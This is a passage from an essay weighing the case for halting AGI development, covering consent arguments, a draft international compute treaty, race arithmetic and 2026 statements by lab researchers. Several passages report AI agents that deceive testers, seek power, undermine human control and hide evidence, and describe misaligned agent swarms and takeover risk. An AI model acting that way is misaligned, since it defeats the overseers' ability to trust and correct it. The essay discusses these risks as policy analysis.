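which is a lot of deaths for one product. If he also counted the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the figure would be 10 billion. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, does not rely on either result. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions, such as that nobody should ever cross a street, since doing so has some minute chance of setting off a world war. He also thinks that arguing about distant generations is a detour when the people at risk include the reader.

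The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He reasons that other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström does not give his own number, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10%.

He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release had an independent 2% chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Real releases are not independent, because a method that works for one model will probably work for a similar one, so the total risk would grow more slowly. But he is right that a limit on the total risk is much stricter than the same limit on each release.

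A modest probability of catastrophe is not enough to justify halting AGI development. A halt would also have to reduce the risk, and its benefits would have to outweigh its harms. People can therefore agree that a 10% risk is intolerable and disagree about whether to stop. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and he wants governments and companies to try many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He does not think a global moratorium is the only measure that would help.

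### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on superintelligence until two conditions were met. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), early supporters included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

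Lifting the ban would require "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable. Consensus is a weaker requirement than proof, but it is far from being met. In the AI Impacts survey, more than a third of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more.

The statement does not define "broad" or "strong", or name anyone to judge whether the conditions hold. This probably made it easier to sign, but a government would have to settle both points before it could enforce a ban. The condition about public support also gives people who are confident superintelligence would be safe a reason to support waiting, if they think a change this large should have the public's agreement.

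The ban would apply to superintelligence but not explicitly to AGI. Scher and colleagues think stopping at superintelligence would be too late, because AGI could already set off an intelligence explosion. Their proposed agreement would halt development before that point.

### The argument from consent

Häggström asks his readers to imagine taking a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so a sensible passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5.

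Häggström notes three differences: nobody knows the probability of disaster from AI, far more is at stake, and the taxi driver at least asked the passenger. He thinks all three strengthen Altman's duty to hold back. The lack of permission clearly does. It is less clear that the other two do, because an unknown probability could be well below 1%, and a good outcome from AI might be worth much more to each person than five minutes. If the passenger were dying and on the way to hospital, they might tell the driver to jump. Bostrom reasons similarly when he compares superintelligence to risky surgery.

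The argument from consent needs three premises:

1. Companies that build ever more capable AI expose everyone to a serious risk of death.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent.
3. The public has not consented.

#### Is the risk serious?

Häggström admits that people can contest his double-digit estimate, but he thinks AI companies should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He argues that their present tests cannot show this, partly because no set of tests covers every situation. If a model can deceive its testers, they can trust the results only if they already know that it will not deceive them. The testers also have to use the model before anyone knows whether it is safe.

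He finds one precedent for risking everything under this kind of uncertainty. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but their report concluded that further work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 after concluding that it was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources. OpenAI also called for further research.

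Both gambles succeeded, as did the release of GPT-5. This is some evidence against a high risk from each release. If 20 releases had each carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of surviving them all would have been only about 12%. But Häggström's main concern is with more capable models, and the safety of weaker ones is little evidence that those will be safe.

#### Do people need permission to impose risks?

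Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that we all put other people at risk without asking. We might run over a pedestrian while driving to work, or pass on the flu when we stop to chat. If these risks are acceptable, imposing a risk of death cannot be wrong in itself.

Häggström would accept very small risks, and says he would not object to a driver's manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him. Driving also differs from building AGI in how people share the risks, since most people who face the risks of driving also benefit from roads. Elected governments set speed limits, test drivers and punish reckless ones, but nothing comparable limits the risk that an AI company may impose on the world.

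Decker answers that anyone who argues about the size of a risk has already accepted consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action matter. This does not follow, because many duties apply only above some level of danger. A person can think it wrong to drive drunk and permissible to drive sober without adding up the good and bad effects of every journey.

Decker also argues that extinction would only change when people die, since everyone now alive will die anyway unless AGI prevents it. But the passengers in the taxi will also die one day, and that doesn't give the driver the right to jump the bridge. Decker's better argument is that people would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Many might, but predicting that people would agree is different from asking them. If a patient is awake, a surgeon asks before operating, even when sure the patient would agree.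 The argument also assumes that AGI would deliver immortality, which nobody can promise.

#### Whose consent would count?

Patients have the right to refuse medical treatment. If each of 8 billion people had the same right to refuse AGI, one refusal would stop it. Häggström accepts that this would amount to a ban, and that the same rule would have blocked much of the technological progress that made people richer. Yet he quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that anything weaker "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He concludes that informed consent in the medical sense does not suit projects that affect whole societies.

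He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This is a more reasonable demand, but the leading companies are in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, and an American election could not give consent for the other 96%. Only some kind of international decision would come close to giving everyone's consent.

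The demand for consent might also count against a halt, because people with fatal diseases that AI could help cure have not agreed to wait. Supporters of a halt can reply that failing to rescue someone is usually less serious than putting them in danger, a distinction most people accept. That reply is less convincing when a government forbids the rescue, so the case for asking people before building AGI also supports asking them before banning it.

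#### Did anyone prove earlier technologies safe?

Yudkowsky and Soares do not require a proof that AGI is safe. Such a requirement may seem unfair, since no one proved that aeroplanes, vaccines or electricity were safe before people started using them. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* they answer "No", and add that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. A proof about a computer program assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers expect. Attackers have broken that assumption by rapidly changing the memory cells on either side of a protected cell, which electrically disturbs the protected cell and changes its contents.

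Proponents of this view say they approve of society taking justified risks, but that AI developers know far too little for this one to be justified. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, where the passengers have better reasons to stop than a faulty seatbelt. Earlier technologies also gave people the chance to learn from accidents. A plane crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, but everyone else can ground the fleet.

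### What the public says

Polls suggest that most Americans support waiting. According to Particle.news' *Hundreds Sign Cross-Spectrum Call to Prohibit Superintelligent AI Development*, the organisers of the Superintelligence Statement cited a survey in which 64% of Americans favoured a delay. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters. It reports in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) that more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI systems, rejected "fast-and-loose development" and wanted companies held accountable for harm.

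The institute campaigns for these policies, and it asked voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. That format tends to produce large majorities when one statement is hard to disagree with, and few people would defend fast, careless development of anything. Favouring oversight is also a much weaker position than favouring a ban. The 64% support for a delay is more relevant here, though people can answer a survey question without weighing the medicines or income they might give up.

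Häggström wants voters to decide after a campaign in which they learn about the issue, so by his standard these answers are neither consent nor an informed refusal. But they count against the claim that the public has tacitly agreed to the race. They also fit the finding, from a different question, that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

### What a halt would require

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, published a draft of an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. They think the halt would have to be global. If only the United States stopped, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, they think someone else would catch up, probably within a couple of years. Under the draft agreement, the two countries would therefore lead a coalition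 and press every other country to join.

The draft limits the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would prohibit training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

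To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips using sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers, and inspectors would have continuing access to the facilities. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions, and members could eventually take other steps to disrupt their work.

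*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the book's supplement, argues that a shutdown is more practical than it sounds, because only a few suppliers make the key parts of advanced chips. *Draconian measures can increase the risk* objects to the usual comparison between AI chips and uranium. Governments can control uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity it generates, but AI chips have many uses, so controlling them means monitoring a much wider range of activity.

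#### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. Eventually people could train dangerous systems on home computers. The authors doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

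They therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance with the agreement harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only permitted methods.

The halt might last for decades. The authors suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have spent years solving problems successfully and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Their conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. Their scientific test is more specific than the Superintelligence Statement's because it requires a record of success as well as agreement.

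#### The costs its advocates admit

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would deprive people of useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up America's lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they think a race to superintelligence is more likely to end in tyranny, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

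Yudkowsky and Soares would set the limit on private ownership even lower, at around eight H100s. They write in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* that they take no joy in this, but they reason that a limit that is too low would frustrate some people's projects, while one that is too high could kill everyone. Their argument is persuasive only if the limit would work and the risk is as high as they believe.

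MacAskill doubts that a halt will happen, and thinks a badly designed one could do harm. If only the leading companies stopped, others could catch up, and the race would resume with more competitors. He leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress now would be good, because AI would then begin to improve itself while computing power was scarcer. That would limit how far it could go through better software alone, and give society an earlier warning. He also worries that calls for a ban discourage people from less drastic work. He once tried to persuade a potential donor, who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, to start giving. The donor took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it.

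A commenter replied to MacAskill that a collection of smaller measures would not delay AGI by decades or make it safe. To try to address both concerns, Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as political support grows. But they warn that waiting makes a halt harder, because chips spread and algorithms improve. They accept that their proposed agreement might fail even if countries sign it. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

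## The view that worried people should keep building

People who fear AGI and build it anyway mostly start from the suspicion that someone else would carry on if they stopped, which is what makes a halt hard to keep. They also argue that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, and that people inside the leading companies can influence how everyone else behaves. These arguments don't require optimism. Someone who thinks AI has a 40% chance of killing everyone could still take a job at a frontier lab because they expect to lower that chance to 39%.

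### The argument from competition

Suppose a careful lab would run a 10% risk of existential catastrophe by building AGI, and a less careful rival would run a 20% risk. To keep things simple, suppose too that whoever builds AGI first settles the outcome, that the careful lab would finish first if it competed, and that there is no risk if nobody builds. If the careful lab builds, the risk is 10%. If it stops, the rival goes ahead with some probability *q*, and the risk is 20% × *q*. Building is the safer choice when

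0.10 < 0.20 × *q*, which means *q* > 0.5.

So the lab should build if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to go ahead without it. If *q* is 80%, stopping leaves the world with a 16% risk instead of a 10% risk. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, stopping adds 480 million expected deaths. This is how someone who thinks the machine might kill everyone can still see building it as a way to save lives.

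The argument is stronger with several rivals, because *q* is then the chance that at least one goes ahead. If three rivals each independently have a 40% chance of going ahead, *q* is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

The answer changes if the careful lab's own work speeds up the rival. Labs learn from each other's products and hire each other's staff, and a lab that fears losing may be less careful. The careful lab might also lose the race. In the table, stopping always leaves a risk of 20% × *q*, and only the consequences of building vary.

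| If the careful lab keeps building | Risk if it builds | Building is safer if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| It always finishes first | 10% | 50% |
| It finishes first half the time | 15% | 75% |
| It finishes first half the time, and the race raises the rival's risk to 30% | 20% | 100% (never) |
| It finishes first half the time, and its good example lowers the rival's risk to 12% | 11% | 55% |

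The careful lab's discoveries also speed up the rival, which leaves less time for safety research. Suppose that without those discoveries the rival would take three years longer, and that safety research during those years would cut the rival's risk from 20% to 12%. If the careful lab stops, the remaining risk is 12% × *q*, so even a careful lab that was certain to win should build only if *q* is above 83%.

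It is easy to overestimate *q*, the chance that the rival would go ahead after the careful lab had stopped, because nobody has seen that happen. People have only seen rivals race while the careful lab races too. A rival that looks 90% certain to build AGI today might be only 40% likely to do so if the leading company had stopped and was telling governments why. In the simple case, the risk after stopping would then be 8%, and stopping would be safer.

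The calculation also measures only the total risk, not who imposes it. Someone who accepts Häggström's argument from consent could reply that a company has no right to expose people to a 10% risk just because another company would expose them to a worse one.

### Access to models and influence over rivals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a slowdown a few years ago would have achieved little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

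If Amodei is right, someone had to build today's models before researchers could do the most useful safety work. But that does not mean anyone has to build the next ones yet. A lab could stop training stronger models and spend years studying the ones it has. Amodei partly agrees, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Researchers can also study frontier models without working for the companies that make them. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Outside researchers don't face that pressure, but they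 see only what the companies or the law allow them to see.

Amodei justifies Anthropic's existence mainly by its influence on other companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic is supposed to show that responsible practices are possible and put rivals at a disadvantage if they don't copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

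This approach, which matches the last row of the table, could plausibly spread good habits. But Amodei admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both. He thinks the benefits don't justify this, because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence and believes a company in second place could also set an example.

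Nobody has measured whether Anthropic has done more to make its rivals safer or to make them faster. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Even if it made those sacrifices, they don't show which effect on rivals was larger.

### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), he had been at Anthropic for about four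 months and left two months before his shares would have vested, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as marketing.

News reports often reduced this to a claim that AI will kill everyone. Coxon's argument was more specific, as Stanciuc explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Including what he wrote about his colleagues' beliefs, he made four claims:

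- People building AI earnestly believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
- The companies' safety work is genuine, but inadequate given the pressure they are under.
- Researchers can see the hazards, and continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped.
- Private companies should not decide alone whether to develop AI this capable.

He told CNN that his fear was about AI improving itself, and not about what present models can do.

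Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half that "Jacob is correct here". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected posts by AI company staff, shows that he was responding to the post about what AI developers believe. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop one, but that it was trying its best. He agreed with Coxon about the danger but disagreed, at least in emphasis, about whether the company was behaving responsibly.

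Hubinger's post did not explain why he stays, but staying is compatible with a 10% risk estimate, which does not show whether the risk would rise or fall if he left. If nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, an alignment researcher has plenty to do. He also considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), so he need not think his employer is endangering the world yet.

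The two men also had different jobs, so each may have made the right decision for his own position. Coxon helped make models more capable, so his departure slightly reduced the effort going into the race, while Hubinger's would reduce the effort going into trying to make it survivable.

Anthropic is harder to defend in this way. The lack of a plan is a good reason for Hubinger to keep working, but it is also a reason for Anthropic not to train a much stronger model. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That commitment is weak because a company can believe indefinitely that something is possible without knowing how to do it. By Hubinger's account, a company that promised to stop unless it had a plan would have to stop before building superintelligence.

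Several colleagues backed him. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who previously worked at Google DeepMind, called the concern common among her peers and wrote that there is no viable scientific plan yet for the risks of self-improving AI. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. These people chose to speak, so their accounts don't show what share of staff agree.

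#### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano is an alignment researcher and a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

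Christiano's argument starts with AI that can do AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate this research fully within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Full automation might then set off an intelligence explosion, though diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power could prevent one. If an explosion does happen, he thinks the following six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes this would lead to superintelligence.

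Companies train AI agents to maximize reward. An agent trained this way might seek power, undermine human control and hide the evidence to pursue goals it has come to associate with reward. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this is more than a theoretical possibility. He expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and says most people could then die.

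In September he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Two months later, in a lecture series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, he said of the labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also put the chance that misaligned AI disrupts a listener's normal life within a year at about 20%, counting collateral damage as well as death or enslavement. These figures cover different outcomes, and he had warned in September that his numbers were not stable. Even so, the risk he saw over the coming year seems to have more than doubled.

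In the same lecture, Christiano said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover about as likely as not. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, Wilkins (2026) objects that Christiano's seat on the board undermines his warning. Wilkins asks why AI researchers, if they believe this, don't spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls.

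One answer to Wilkins' objection is that OpenAI would go on training models if Christiano resigned from the committee he joined, which oversees safety. Christiano believes developers can do a lot without waiting for their rivals, including slowing down, sharing evidence about risks and agreeing on standards. Wilkins' objection would be stronger if the committee had no effect, since OpenAI would then have benefited from Christiano's reputation and given up nothing. Christiano said that his joining was not an endorsement, and that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify from outside.

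### The case for leaving

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

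Alignment research may speed up the race to build AGI even as it makes models safer, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful and easier to sell. The size of this effect depends on the research. Work on detecting deceptive models probably adds less to sales than work on making models helpful.

Bengio also rejects the argument from competition. He writes that each American company believes it must get to self-improving AI first because it thinks only it would use the technology morally. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon said something similar about Anthropic. At most one company can be the most careful, so if three labs each assign themselves a 10% risk and everyone else 20%, all three will decide to build and at least two will have made a mistake.

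Bengio thinks the United States, China and the companies are all unprepared to build AI safely. In the simple version of the arithmetic, the decision depends on the ratio of the careful lab's risk to its rival's. If the careful lab's risk is 18% and the rival's is 20%, the lab should build only if *q* is above 90%. A small advantage in safety is therefore a poor reason to join a race, particularly when joining makes the race faster.

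Some evidence suggests the advantage is small. Benton thinks luck is part of why Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, and says every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

Bengio has something to gain from resignations. He runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells his readers that it needs people like them. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. But LawZero also makes his advice more practical, since an alignment researcher who leaves a frontier lab does not have to give up the research.

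#### Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson tried to influence a frontier lab from inside. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October 2026 he announced his resignation in The Atlantic and wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed OpenAI's culture more than a lack of rules.

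OpenAI releases its models gradually, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson calls it trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He says the failures get bigger as the systems get more capable, citing the attack on Hugging Face as an example. He wants labs to run more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as Chen reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

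Robinson's experience is evidence against the idea that insiders can make a lab careful enough. He was close to the decisions at OpenAI for a long time, and concluded that the company moved from launch to launch too quickly. This is only one person's experience, though, and OpenAI might have been less careful without him.

#### Replies to the call to leave

Coxon told Time magazine that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio quotes this as a description of fatalism, but it is also a fair summary of a reasonable argument, since no single researcher can end the race by resigning.

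A stronger reply is that Bengio's offer would draw away people who prioritise safety, since his letter is addressed to them. If they all left, the companies would keep their computers, their money and the employees who worry least. The people deciding whether a model was safe enough to release would be, on average, less inclined to say no. If Hubinger had left Anthropic years earlier, he could not have told the public with the same authority that the company lacked a plan.

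Departures can have the opposite effect if they are public, or if enough people leave to slow a company down. Coxon's resignation prompted Hubinger's admission, and within days Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Amodei does not mention Coxon among his reasons, so the timing may be a coincidence. A person deciding whether to leave therefore has to guess how much they could change by staying, who would replace them, and whether anyone would listen to them after they left. Someone who trains more capable models has the weakest case for staying, because their work adds to the danger they fear.

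### What worried builders have proposed

If an agreement brought *q* close to zero, the argument from competition would favour stopping. Anyone who builds AGI only because others would build it anyway should therefore want a way for everyone to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, states that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It has since reached 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines.

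John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because doing so would help make it common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. He wants labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort has to be international and that a badly designed version could make things worse.

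In September Amodei went further and called for the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him the same day, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already disagreed.

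Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. Only the first reason is about competition, so he might not want to stop even if everyone kept an agreement to do so.

#### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, outlined a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially.

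Amodei announced that Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation, in which he calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

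Anthropic will also try a version of the waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so its researchers can go on finding better methods while the training run waits. The waiting periods do more:

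| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, used throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, starting in January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, the waiting period in Amodei's law would initially add much less time than the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Government power to block dangerous training might add the rest, but Lifland expects disputes over that power, because nobody can yet assess the risks well enough to settle such disputes.

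Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. It wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, the group would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. This is also the argument from competition, but the group would first make a serious attempt to lower *q*.

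Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

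The delay may not have cost Anthropic much either. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a company could afford to wait longer.

#### OpenAI's proposed limits

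On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

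Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures within days and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. That would be unfortunate if Christiano is right that training agents to pursue reward is a main source of the danger.

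#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Karpf makes a related complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), although he wants AI companies to face more regulation. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. He also does not think the industry should police itself.

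The suspicion is reasonable. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leading company most. But parts of the plan would be odd for a company trying to capture its regulator. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause even if they follow the new rules. Lifland's group, which would prefer a much stricter policy, supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Rules can benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer, and an independent regulator could keep the useful ones without letting Anthropic choose the speed.

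## The view that the benefits justify a large risk

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he expects great benefits from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how much risk such benefits could justify. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did a lot to persuade people that AI could cause human extinction, and he still takes that danger seriously. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he concludes that if we count only the interests of people alive today, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

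### Surgery for a fatal illness

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient might die in surgery, but will certainly die without treatment. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks that comparison is wrong because someone who refuses to play stays safe. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

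This answer relies on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever is chosen. On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child do no wrong to anyone, because no child misses out. Extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people it killed, but the loss of future generations would not make it worse. The impersonal view counts those generations too, and Bostrom took that view in his best-known earlier work.

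About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in roughly 62 million avoidable deaths.

- If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 62 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.8 percentage points.
- If the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future also count, it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one in 160 million.

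### Launching now or never

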